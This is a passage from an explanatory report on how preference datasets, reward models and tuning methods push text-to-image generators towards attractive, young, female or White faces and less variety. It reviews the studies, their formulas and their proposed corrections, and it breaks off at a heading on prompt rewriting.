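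Companies also choose how much of this tuning to give a model. Krea offers a version called Raw, which it describes as diverse and easy to reshape, alongside the faster Turbo. According to Cloudflare's *Krea 2 Large*, the biggest version has "softer post-training" and produces rawer, more textured results. Other companies also publish models for people who want to do their own tuning. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes an October release that includes a base model for this purpose. Most users never use these versions, and what they see also depends on the program that expands their prompts.

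### How one generator passes its look to another

Krea excludes AI-generated images from pretraining because a model that learns from another model's pictures also learns that model's defaults. This can happen by accident, when a web crawl picks up generated images. It can also be deliberate, as in distillation, where developers train a new model on a strong model's outputs. FLUX.1 Krea is a distilled version of Krea 1, so in that case Krea wanted the look to carry over.

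Lee calls generated images "sticky". Training on them is a shortcut to a good model, but the model will have a recognisable ChatGPT or Nano Banana look. Lee and colleagues say that even a small proportion of generated images shifts a model's output, because they tend to be easier to learn than real ones. The team gives no measurements, so the claim about small proportions rests on Krea's experience alone.

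Generated images would pass on a default even if they influenced a model no more than real images do. Suppose 30% of the women in real portraits are over 60, and each developer's tuning halves the share that its base model has learned. If a model is trained only on real portraits, 15% of the women it draws will be over 60. If a second developer trains on an equal mix of real portraits and the first model's pictures, its base model will learn a share of 22.5%, which tuning will cut to about 11%. Further models made this way will settle at 10%. Tuning causes most of the loss, but the second developer's base model would underrepresent older women even without it.

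Krea's ban on AI-generated images applies only to pretraining. In preference tuning, most of the machine-made pairs include at least one picture by the model being trained, so other pictures in the set may come from other models.

### What developers say about the people in their pictures

Meta and Krea both chose a look on purpose, and their reasons concern light, colour, texture and composition much more than people. Emu's guidelines mention flattering angles but not faces, bodies or age. Dai and colleagues write that they worked on fairness, starting with balanced datasets, but don't say which traits they balanced.

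Krea's complaint that LAION's scorer favours women is the only comment in these cases on which people a model should show. On the model card for FLUX.1 Krea, Black Forest Labs warns only that the model might amplify existing societal biases. Lee and colleagues don't discuss age, body type or attractiveness in their account of Krea 2.

Krea treats plastic-looking skin as a technical flaw, but the choice of skin texture can also affect what kind of people a model draws. Smooth skin makes a face look younger, so training on photographs with visible pores and lines may make those people look older. The effect could be small, because a set of realistic photographs can still consist of good-looking 25-year-olds.

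Developers could easily check the ages and body types of the people in a training set. Krea already uses a vision-language model to name clusters of similar pictures and an automatic tagger to recognise features such as blur, and similar tools could estimate age and body type. One person could also go through a set the size of Emu's by hand in a day or two.

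## How preference data comes to reward attractive faces

Krea used only its own staff's judgments in the second round of its preference tuning. Many other developers use public collections of strangers' choices, or preference models trained on them. Raters for the five collections described here were not asked how good-looking the people in a picture are. Yet all five preference models trained on these collections score more attractive faces higher, and the tendency is strong in four of them.

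### How people's choices are collected

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) gathered people's choices through a web app for generating images. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, so an image the user liked could win several comparisons in a row. The training set contains 583,747 comparisons by 4,375 users. Developers still use a later version with 851,293 pairs, for example in *FestDPO* (2026), which presents a method for tuning fast generators.

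The other collections rely mainly on paid raters. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 50 people to rank images in groups of four and seven more to check their work. Each ranking of four images gives six pairs, so 107,515 groups yielded 645,090 comparisons for training. The full collection is called HPD v2.

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a slower procedure. Raters first scored each of four to nine images from 1 to 7 for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality, and marked faults such as deformed limbs. They then ranked the images. In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built the MHP collection by having three people score each image in a pair on four scales. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) had between 9 and 19 people judge each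 pair for HPDv3, a successor to HPD v2.

| Collection | Preference model | What the instructions tell raters to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | PickScore | Which image they personally prefer |
| HPD v2 | HPSv2 | "Universal and personal aesthetic appeal", image quality and match with the prompt |
| ImageRewardDB | ImageReward | Match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness |
| MHP | MPS | Aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt, and an overall assessment |
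| HPDv3 | HPSv3 | Fine detail, artistry and aesthetics, among other things, and then which image they prefer |

Raters' taste affects their judgments even where the instructions seem most neutral. The highest grade on ImageReward's fidelity scale is for "beautiful and coordinated pictures" without errors, and in borderline cases raters have to consider which image they would prefer to receive. MHP defines aesthetics by composition, light, colour and atmosphere, but its overall score allows for personal preference. Under the HPD v2 guidelines, a more appealing and better-made image should beat one that fits the prompt better.

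The raters are also mostly young. Only seven of the 57 people who worked on HPD v2 were 35 or older, and 89% of the HPDv3 raters were between 18 and 40. Ma and colleagues consider this an advantage because it captures the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers".

HPSv3 was trained only on rated pairs for which confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. This filter removes careless clicks, but also pairs on which tastes differ. If most raters prefer the better-looking face, pairs in which one face is better-looking are more likely to remain.

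### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one image beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. In training, the choices are known and the scores are not. The developers adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss:

loss = −log P(chosen image wins) = log(1 + e^(score of rejected image − score of chosen image))

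Suppose the network gives the chosen portrait a score of 0 and the rejected one a score of 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chosen portrait then has a 27% chance of winning, and the loss is 1.31. If training reverses the two scores, the chance rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. Ma and colleagues show that PickScore, ImageReward, MPS and the HPS models all use versions of this loss.

The same calculation shows how attractiveness can earn a bonus. Take pairs of portraits that are equally sharp and fit the prompt equally well, and suppose raters pick the better-looking person 60% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the model also predicts 60%, which requires a lead of

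log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

If raters chose the picture of the better-looking person 55% of the time, the network would score it 0.20 higher than the other picture. At 70%, the gap would be 0.85. The data don't record why raters chose a picture, so the network learns to reward whatever the chosen pictures have in common.

In a test for ImageReward, raters agreed with each other on only about 65% of image pairs. When developers pool the choices, opposite tastes largely cancel out, but a mild preference that most raters share, such as one for attractive faces, remains.

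### Asking about quality still favours attractive faces

Psychologists have long known that people credit good-looking individuals with other good qualities, a tendency called the attractiveness halo effect. *What is beautiful is still good*, a recent study of beauty filters, found that participants rated the same people as more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy when a filter had made them more attractive.

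Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether attractiveness also affects judgments of image quality. Their 47 participants each ranked 20 sets of four faces and believed that a computer had generated all of them. Half of the pictures were actually photographs from CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution collection of celebrity portraits, and the rest came from a generator trained on it.

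One group had to rank the pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and the other by aesthetic preference. Everyone then rated the faces from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

The main analysis used only the two photographs in each set, to keep flaws in generated images from affecting the result. If a participant ranked a photograph they had rated 70 for attractiveness above one they had rated 55, the difference was 15 points. Mannering and colleagues averaged these differences for each participant and tested whether the averages tended to be above zero.

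The differences were above zero in both the fidelity group (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic group (p = 0.0006), and were larger in the aesthetic group (p = 0.028). These p-values are good evidence that attractiveness had an effect, but they don't show how large it was.

Faces that participants found trustworthy also tended to rank higher, though the evidence was weaker. Familiar faces did not rank significantly higher, so participants were probably not just favouring celebrities they recognised.

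The order of the questions is a weakness. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so putting a face first may have led them to rate it as more attractive.

The analysis also assumes that the two photographs were equally good. None was labelled "blurry", and an AI-image detector rated the generated pictures as more likely to be fake than the real ones in 87 of the 100 sets. But neither check compares the two photographs' lighting or retouching. Better-looking celebrities may well have more flattering portraits, in which case some participants were judging quality correctly.

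The study is also small, with 47 people in two groups. Celebrity portraits probably vary less in looks than pictures of the general public, so the effect could be stronger with ordinary faces.

### What this could do to a leaderboard

Public leaderboards rank generators by similar choices. On LMArena, a user types a prompt, sees one image from each of two models and picks the better one. The site turns the results into Elo ratings, a system developed for chess:

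P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B) / 400))

The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. A lead of 400 Elo points equals a lead of about 2.3 in a preference model's score.

Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate such a contest between real and generated faces. One version used less attractive photographs and more attractive generated faces, and the other did the reverse. Both sides started at 1,500 points, and the team repeated each contest 10,000 times with the comparisons in random order. The formula above converts the final ratings into the win rates in the table.

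| Faces compared (average attractiveness) | Instruction | Elo lead of generated faces | Win rate of generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated 67.9, real 34.1 | Fidelity | 117 | 66% |
| | Aesthetic preference | 131 | 68% |
| | Both groups | 124 | 67% |
| Generated 53.7, real 63.5 | Fidelity | 3 | 50% |
| | Aesthetic preference | −24 | 47% |
| | Both groups | −12 | 48% |

The generated faces beat the real photographs in about two-thirds of comparisons when the generated faces were much more attractive, and in slightly under half when they were somewhat less attractive. A straight line between the two combined results would put the generated faces about 19 points ahead at equal attractiveness, so the photographs seem to have gained no advantage from being real.

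The 124 points probably overstate the effect. The team selected the faces using attractiveness ratings that participants gave after ranking them. If putting a face in first place led participants to rate it higher afterward, the "more attractive" side would contain many pictures that had already won. Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as evidence of a possible weakness, not as a measurement of any existing leaderboard.

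Leaderboards also include many prompts without a face. If a fifth of comparisons depended on a face, and a generator with attractive faces won 67% of those and half of the rest, it would win 53.4% overall, a lead of about 24 Elo points. That could still separate two closely matched models.

Developers therefore have some incentive to make faces more attractive, whether or not they intend to. Mannering and colleagues found that at least ten of the 18 open-weight models on LMArena's text-to-image leaderboard in August 2026 had undergone preference tuning. Three had not, and the documentation for the other five was unclear.

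### Which facial features raise the score

To test whether preference models have learned the same tendency, the team edited 100 celebrity portraits. A program changed one of 40 attributes at a time, such as "young", "chubby" or "attractive", strengthening or weakening it by four random amounts, which produced 16,000 images. The team scored them all with the caption "a photo of a face" and calculated how closely the scores followed the strength of the edit.

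| Scoring model | Correlation with "attractive" | Rank among the 40 attributes | Other strong correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st | Chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st | Young 0.56, oval face 0.55 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st | Oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st | Pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th | Narrow eyes −0.39, necklace −0.34 |
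| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | No stronger than 0.31 | Below 5th | Blond hair 0.37, pointy nose 0.35 |
| CLIP | No stronger than 0.27 | Below 5th | Heavy make-up −0.33, bushy eyebrows 0.33 |

A correlation of 0.68 means edit strength accounts for about 46% of the variation in the score, while 0.30 means about 9%. The correlations with "young" and "chubby" suggest that preference models also reward youth and thinness, two traits that audits find in generated people. Abdel Magid and colleagues separately found racial and gender bias in several of these models.

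CLIP and LAION's scorer served as controls because neither was trained on choices between images. Several of the preference models began as versions of CLIP, which suggests that their higher scores for attractive faces came from the preference data. However, the preference models share some training data, so their results are not independent. Nearly half of HPSv3's training pairs come from HPD v2, Pick-a-Pic and ImageRewardDB.

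Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward has the weakest correlation of the five because its raters were told the least about personal taste. Those raters also had to score every image before ranking, which may have made them look more carefully. Both explanations are plausible, but ImageReward also differs in its raters, prompts and network design. Training the same network on two sets of labels, collected with different instructions for the same images, would separate these causes.

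The bias also depends on the caption. When a language model wrote a detailed caption for each edited face, the correlation with "attractive" usually fell, and for ImageReward it disappeared. A detailed caption gives the scoring model more to compare with the picture, so the bias is probably strongest for short prompts such as "a portrait of a doctor", which leave appearance to the default.

### Edited faces and real photographs

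Editing software may change more than the intended attribute. Making a face "attractive" could also smooth the skin or sharpen the picture, and Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

A scorer's apparent preference for a skin tone in generated pictures may not carry over to photographs. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened and darkened the skin in 54 generated pictures and 210 photographs in small steps. LAION's scorer clearly scored darker skin higher in the generated pictures. In the photographs, it scored lighter skin higher, but the effect was less than a sixth as large. Its main tendency there was to score the unaltered photograph highest and mark down changes in either direction.

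If edits lowered scores equally in both directions, they would not produce the correlations with "attractive", which require scores to rise from one end of the scale to the other. But edits could produce these correlations if they look less natural in the unattractive direction. Xu also concludes that stretching or narrowing a body in a picture is not a valid test of bias about body type, because the distortion itself affects the score. Mannering and colleagues used a program that works differently, but similar caution applies to their results for "chubby".

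They therefore also scored unedited photographs, concentrating on HPSv3 because the other preference models had been trained almost entirely on generated images. HPSv3's scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in the score. Editing errors therefore can't be the only explanation, though attractive people may still have better photographs.

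A further test used LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors as a penalty increases. "Attractive" was the last of the 40 attributes to drop out, at a penalty of 0.63. The second last, "wearing hat", dropped out at 0.25. For CelebA-HQ portraits, then, the "attractive" label helps predict the HPSv3 score more than any other label does. The dataset has no label for good lighting or skilful retouching, so the regression could not compare attractiveness with those.

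In one example, Mannering and colleagues generated an attractive face with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, then blurred the picture and used GPT Image 2, from 2026, to restore it as an unattractive face. The older picture had misshapen irises and overly smooth skin, but ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored it higher than the newer one. PickScore gave it 20.52 against 20.03, which corresponds to a 62% chance of winning the comparison.

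### Taking attractiveness out of the score

Tuning a generator on these scores makes its faces more attractive, as Mannering and colleagues also found, so they looked for a way to correct the scores. In their view, attractiveness should affect a score only when the prompt asks for it. For all other prompts, they replace the original score S with

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

where A is the attractiveness of the face as estimated by a neural network, and β₀ and β₁ are two numbers to be learned. Suppose one portrait scores 10.0 and has an attractiveness of 0.9, while another scores 9.5 and has an attractiveness of 0.4. If β₀ is −1 and β₁ is 0, both end up with 9.1.

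The team chooses the two numbers by minimising

loss = ‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ · I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second contains the mutual information I(A; Ŝ), which measures how much one can learn about the score from the attractiveness of the face and is zero if the two are independent. The weight λ determines how much the scores may change to reduce the mutual information.

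The team made 10,000 images of people with each of five generators, used 1,000 to set β₀ and β₁, and tested the correction on the other 9,000. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 combinations of generator and preference model, the correlation ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and was at most 0.11 afterwards.

The correlations before correction are much lower than the 0.49 to 0.68 for edited faces. The generated pictures differ in many other ways that affect the score, and their prompts describe the person, which may weaken the bias. The edited-face correlations therefore overstate how much attractiveness matters when preference models score ordinary output. But small differences can still add up when a developer tunes a generator on such scores over many steps.

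The correction takes little compute, but it depends on how a second model rates attractiveness. That model was trained on CelebA and SCUT-FBP5500, and it matches CelebA's yes-or-no labels 81% of the time. If it underrates the faces of some group, the correction will subtract too little from their scores and give them an unintended advantage. The correction could also leave a preference for youth or thinness partly in place wherever those traits don't affect the model's ratings.

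The team tested only the corrected scores, not a generator tuned on them. Even a perfectly corrected score would only stop preference tuning from widening the attractiveness gap. Any part of the gap that came from training images or hand-picked fine-tuning sets would remain.

Better data would address the problem earlier. Mannering and colleagues suggest asking raters about fidelity, having them score several qualities separately, and experimenting with time limits. Participants who spent longer on the survey showed less bias, though this could have been due to chance.

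### What if people simply want attractive faces?

Someone who asks for a portrait of a doctor may prefer the doctor to be handsome. If so, a preference model that scores handsome doctors higher is predicting people's choices correctly, and removing the effect would make it less accurate. Pick-a-Pic gives this objection some support, because its users judged pictures they had requested themselves and nobody told them what to value.

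The fidelity group's results in the experiment answer part of the objection. Its members were asked to judge image quality, not which face they liked, and they still tended to rank the more attractive face higher. A leaderboard or preference model that relies on such answers will partly measure how attractive the people shown are, even if its makers describe the result as quality.

But "fidelity/quality" is ambiguous, and some participants may have thought that a good picture of a face should show an attractive one. They also believed that all the faces were generated. Generators often make mistakes such as uneven eyes, so participants may have taken any irregularity in a real face for an error. That would be a reasonable guess, and not necessarily a halo effect.

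The fidelity group also does not show what people want when they use a generator, because participants ranked strangers' faces with no purpose in mind. An illustrator working on a novel about a retired miner, or a hospital making a leaflet, might choose differently from someone designing a perfume advertisement.

Even if most users prefer attractive faces, a company could score images by each user's preferences instead of using one score for everyone. Pick-a-Pic records which choices came from the same anonymous user, and Bai and colleagues used this to fit separate preferences for the 631 people with the most comparisons. The company would still have to choose a starting point for new users.

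Choices between single images also cannot show how much variety people want. Someone might pick the better-looking of two doctors every time, but still object if all the doctors in a set of 20 looked like fashion models. To find out, researchers would have to ask raters to compare sets of images made from the same prompt.

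## What happens when images are optimised for a preference score

A preference model that scores attractive faces higher affects a generator only when someone uses its scores. Developers can use them to choose among finished images, to retrain the generator, or to steer a single image towards a higher score. All three methods also favour features that the score rewards but the user never mentioned.

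### From a score to an image

The simplest method is best-of-n selection, in which the generator makes several images for one prompt and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose half of a model's portraits show an attractive face, and these always outscore the others. If the system keeps the best of four, it selects a less attractive face only when all four candidates have one, which happens one time in 16. The share of attractive faces rises from 50% to 94%, although the generator hasn't changed. Real scores also depend on other things, so the actual shift would be smaller.

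Direct preference optimisation retrains the generator on pairs of images, one preferred and one rejected. The pairs can come from people or from a scoring model. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, had generators fill in a missing part of a picture in 16 different ways, then paired the version that a scorer rated highest with the one it rated lowest. For a diffusion model, the loss on each pair is

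loss = −log σ(β · (improvement on preferred image − improvement on rejected image))

The loss falls when the model improves more on the preferred image than on the rejected one. Improvement is how much the network's prediction error on an image has fallen since tuning began. As in the Bradley–Terry model, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

In reinforcement learning, the generator makes new images during training, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used version, compares images made from the same prompt:

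advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If four portraits score 10, 11, 11 and 12, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 10.9, 11, 11 and 11.1 give the same advantages, because the formula divides by the spread. A tiny bonus for a pretty face can therefore have a large effect when the portraits are otherwise equally good.

A scoring model is usually a neural network, so a computer can calculate how to change each pixel to raise the score. Methods such as AlignProp and DRaFT back-propagate the score, which means they continue this calculation back through the generator and use the result to adjust its weights.

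ReNO leaves the generator alone and adjusts the random noise it starts from. It makes an image, calculates which small change in the noise would raise the score, and repeats:

new noise = old noise + η · gradient of [K(noise) + λ · score(image, prompt)]

Here η is the step size, λ is the weight of the score, and K is a term that keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise.

Developers can combine these methods, as Krea did for Krea 2. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that GRPO-based methods score highest among published methods (*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*).

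### How far tuning can move a default

A generator tuned only to raise its score may learn to make strange images that the scorer happens to overrate. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and maximise

average score − β · (distance from the original model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, give the ideal solution:

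p*(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

Here p(x) is the probability of an image x before tuning, p*(x) is its probability afterwards, and r(x) is its score. The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose half of a model's portraits show attractive faces, those portraits score 1 point higher than the rest, and β is 0.5. Tuning multiplies their weight by e², or about 7.4, so their share rises to 7.4 / (7.4 + 1) = 88%. The table shows other values of β. Its last column uses a score lead of 0.41 points, which a preference model learns if raters choose the better-looking person 60% of the time.

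| β | Attractive faces after tuning, lead of 1 | Attractive faces after tuning, lead of 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 84% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 98% |

When β is 1, the share of attractive faces equals the rate at which raters chose them. With a smaller β, tuning exaggerates the raters' taste, so nearly every image can have a feature they only mildly preferred. As β approaches zero, only the highest-scoring image remains.

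Real training stops short of this ideal, and a network cannot adjust the probability of each image separately. Liu and colleagues also point out a weakness in the penalty, which is estimated during training from images that the current model makes. Once the model has stopped drawing old faces, none appear in these images, so the penalty does not push the model to draw them again.

### Faces become more attractive, younger and more female

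Mannering and colleagues tuned two generators on preference scores: Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1, using AlignProp, and a small generator of celebrity faces on PickScore, using DRaFT. Training lasted three epochs, or passes through the training material. After each epoch, the team made 5,000 images and had a neural network rate the faces for attractiveness from 0 to 1. The average rating rose over the three epochs in both models. The ratings also became more alike, though partly because many were already close to the maximum.

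The team then made 1,000 faces with the celebrity-face generator before tuning and 1,000 after, starting from the same noise. The tuned faces were younger and more often female, and many non-White faces became White. This generator takes no prompt, so these are all changes in its default.

Optimising for a score can also override what a user asks for. Mannering and colleagues gave three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and applied 20 steps of ReNO with HPSv2.1. The average predicted attractiveness of the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. It also rose for SD-Turbo, the third generator. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt into account, so it should have given these faces lower scores, but PixArt-α's average HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348.

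A smaller test with PixArt-α used 100 images for each of three prompts: an unattractive face, an attractive one and just "a face". After 50 steps, nearly all the faces looked very attractive, whatever the prompt. Of the 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and three from female to male. Almost all those that changed age group became younger. The classifier labelled every face White before and after, so this test could not reveal any racial drift.

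Optimisation also removes visual flaws, and software may rate a face as prettier or younger because the picture is cleaner. That could account for part of the rise in attractiveness, but it is a less convincing explanation for 61 changes of sex in one direction and three in the other.

### Sexualised bodies and changes of race

Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO to test several scorers on three generators that turn noise into a picture in one step. For the first test, they wrote prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". The prompts always gave the person's sex, and many also gave a race and an activity, but none described clothing. A classifier rated each image as neutral or as one of three levels of not-safe-for-work content, and the team counted every image rated above neutral.

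When the team optimised for PickScore, the share of images above neutral rose by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male. The increase in exposed skin was 2.3 times as large for female subjects as for male subjects. In some examples, optimisation removed people's clothes or put them in sexualised poses.

The reason may be PickScore's training data, which came from Pick-a-Pic users who wrote their own prompts. An earlier audit found child sexual abuse material in that data, so some of the choices PickScore learned from probably came from people who wanted sexual images.

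A second test used prompts that gave only an occupation and a setting, such as a doctor working in a hospital. Generators rarely draw a varied group of people for such prompts, so the team searched for starting noise that produced, for example, a Black female doctor. They then optimised the image and checked whether the person's apparent race had changed. To classify race, they compared each picture's CLIP embedding with those of photographs in the Chicago Face Database, where the people pictured had stated their own race.

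After optimisation with HPS, 89.2% of the people who started out as non-White appeared White. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with plain CLIP. People who started out as White nearly always stayed White.

The search for special noise makes this result harder to interpret. If a generator usually draws White doctors, almost any change to such noise might bring the usual doctor back, regardless of the scorer. But when the team optimised for a lower score instead, non-White people mostly kept their apparent race, and with HPS and ImageReward more people came to look Black. The scorers must therefore cause at least some of the drift.

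The race classifier is another concern, because it and HPS both build on CLIP. Optimisation might move an image towards the "White" region of CLIP's embedding space without making the person look White to a human. This is unlikely to explain all of the drift, since ImageReward builds on BLIP rather than CLIP and still produced a large drift.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of matched pictures that differ mainly in the race or sex of the person. On average, HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt contained a negative word such as "dishonest". For occupations, the scorers tended to give higher scores to pictures of whichever sex does most of that job in the United States. The differences were smaller in pictures that showed uniforms and workplaces. Matched pictures can also differ in earrings, facial hair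 or background, so race and sex may not explain all of the difference in scores.

Both ReNO experiments used small open models, and one-step generators may have biases that slower ones lack. ReNO also optimises each picture heavily for a high score, with 100 optimisation steps in the study by Abdel Magid and colleagues. The percentages therefore show what the scorers reward, but they don't predict how much a commercial model's default would shift after ordinary tuning.

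### Different scorers can push in opposite directions

Mannering and colleagues found that optimising images for HPSv2.1 changed men into women. In the occupation test by Abdel Magid and colleagues, optimising for ImageReward changed more than 39% of women into men. The two studies used different prompts and scorers, so a fair comparison needs one generator tuned separately on each scorer.

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did this with a video generator in *From Preferences to Prejudice*. Each prompt described a person from one of seven ethnic groups doing one of 42 everyday activities, such as baking cookies, without specifying the person's sex. They made ten videos per prompt and used three vision-language models to classify the people in them. They report an index of men minus women, which the table converts to the share of men.

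| Scorer used for tuning | Men in the videos |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | 61% |
| PickScore | 69% |
| Scorer trained to prefer men | 98% |
| Scorer trained to prefer women | 65% |

Cai and colleagues had also scored still images of men and women doing these activities. HPSv2.0 strongly favoured men, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore slightly favoured women, so a scorer's preference predicted the direction of the change but not its size. HPSv2.1 favoured women by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, yet the share of men fell by 29 percentage points.

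Tuning had much less effect on race. The team's scores for race fall below the minimum its stated formula allows, but they make sense if the team compared each group's share with an equal split among only the groups that appeared. If so, White people made up 89% of the people shown before tuning, 87% after tuning on HPSv2.0, 93% on HPSv2.1 and 88% on PickScore. Four ethnic groups appeared before tuning, but only two did after tuning on either version of HPS.

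This shift is much weaker than the 89.2% that Abdel Magid and colleagues found with HPS. When Cai and colleagues scored still images directly, both HPS versions even gave images of White people slightly below-average scores. The studies used different pictures and prompts, and a scorer's racial bias may well depend on both.

The last two rows of the table come from scorers that the team deliberately biased. They collected 2.94 million pairs of images, each with one image of a man and one of a woman from the same ethnic group doing the same thing. They trained one scorer to always rate the woman's image higher and the other to always rate the man's higher. Under the formula for ideal tuning, a neutral scorer that gives men and women equal scores would leave the original 90% unchanged. Correcting an existing imbalance therefore requires a scorer biased in the other direction, and someone has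 to decide how strong that bias should be.

### When the user wants an ugly picture

Preference tuning can also make it harder to get dark, blurred or sad pictures on request. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that tuning every model towards one general taste narrows artistic expression. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions to ask for effects that raters usually dislike, such as poor lighting, missing detail or negative emotions. They then compared each generator's pictures from the original and rewritten captions.

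The table shows average HPSv3 scores. The team scored both pictures against the original caption, so a large drop means the generator made a much less polished picture than usual when asked to.

| Generator | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux (FLUX.1 dev tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP) | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 12.1 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
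| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 |

In about 64% of cases, a vision-language model judged that the picture DanceFlux made from a rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than its original picture did. The evidence for Stable Diffusion is weaker. Tuning on PickScore made its pictures more polished but did not significantly reduce how often the new picture matched the rewritten prompt better than the original did.

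Guo and colleagues also tested facial expressions, using a model that rates from 0 to 1 how well a face shows an emotion. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces but only 0.27 for angry ones, while FLUX.1 dev scored about 0.5 for both.

The scorers have the same problem. Shown both pictures and the rewritten prompt, HPSv3 gave the better match the higher score only 38% of the time. CLIP, which has had no preference training, did so 91% of the time, so difficult prompts probably don't explain HPSv3's failure.

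Nano Banana and FLUX.1 Krea show that a generator can make polished images by default and still make an ugly one on request. Krea's choice of an untuned base model may have helped. Google's training methods are secret, so outsiders can't tell what makes Nano Banana so flexible.

### Loss of variety and ways to limit it

Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1 dev on HPSv2.1 with several methods, then tested it with prompts that explicitly asked for different people, styles, layouts and lighting. Two of the methods produced nearly identical faces. After tuning with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators, average similarity between faces rose from 0.280 to 0.391, and a measure of how many art styles the model could produce fell from 0.179 to 0.044. The model also became worse at drawing the objects listed in a prompt.

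Adding CLIP as a second score partly solved the problem. Face similarity under Flow-GRPO fell back to 0.276, but the style measure recovered only to 0.133.

Chen and colleagues propose correcting the score itself. They noticed that HPSv2.1 overrates glossy images, and that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers such an image's score. Their method learns a similar adjustment to the prompt's embedding and applies it whenever it scores an image. After tuning with the corrected score, face similarity was 0.251 and the style measure 0.253, both better than before tuning. The tuned model scored lower on HPSv2.1 than the Flow-GRPO version but higher on several other quality measures.

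Another approach rewards variety directly. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that clusters similar images made from the same prompt and gives each image a bonus of λ divided by the size of its cluster. Suppose λ is 1 and the software clusters six portraits of young people and two of old people by age. Each portrait of a young person gets a bonus of 0.17, and each portrait of an old person gets 0.5.

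Liu and colleagues compared several such methods, including their own, DRIFT. DRIFT rewards images for differing from others made from the same prompt, adds random noise to the prompt's embedding during training, and drops outliers from each training batch. The table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore.

| Tuning method | Variety | PickScore (rescaled from 0 to 1) |
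|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| GRPO | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| GRPO with the KL penalty | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| DiverseGRPO, which also uses clusters | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| DRIFT | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The usual KL penalty recovered only about a tenth of the variety that GRPO had lost, and DRIFT recovered about a third. The comparison favours DRIFT because its training rewards the same measure of variety. DRIFT also beat the other tuning methods on three further measures, but stayed far below the untuned model on all of them.

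Averaging several scorers can help when their biases differ. Shen and colleagues looked at examples and concluded that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, detailed pictures with vivid colours, while PickScore gives higher scores to dim, simple ones with muted colours. Training on pairs based on the average ranking of nine scorers led to more balanced pictures. But averaging can't cancel a bias that preference models share, such as a bias towards attractive faces.

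The tests of these remedies did not measure the age, weight or attractiveness of the people shown. A generator could do well on the face-similarity test by drawing 20 clearly different people who are all young, thin and good-looking.

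## Prompt rewriting, hidden instructions and sampling settings

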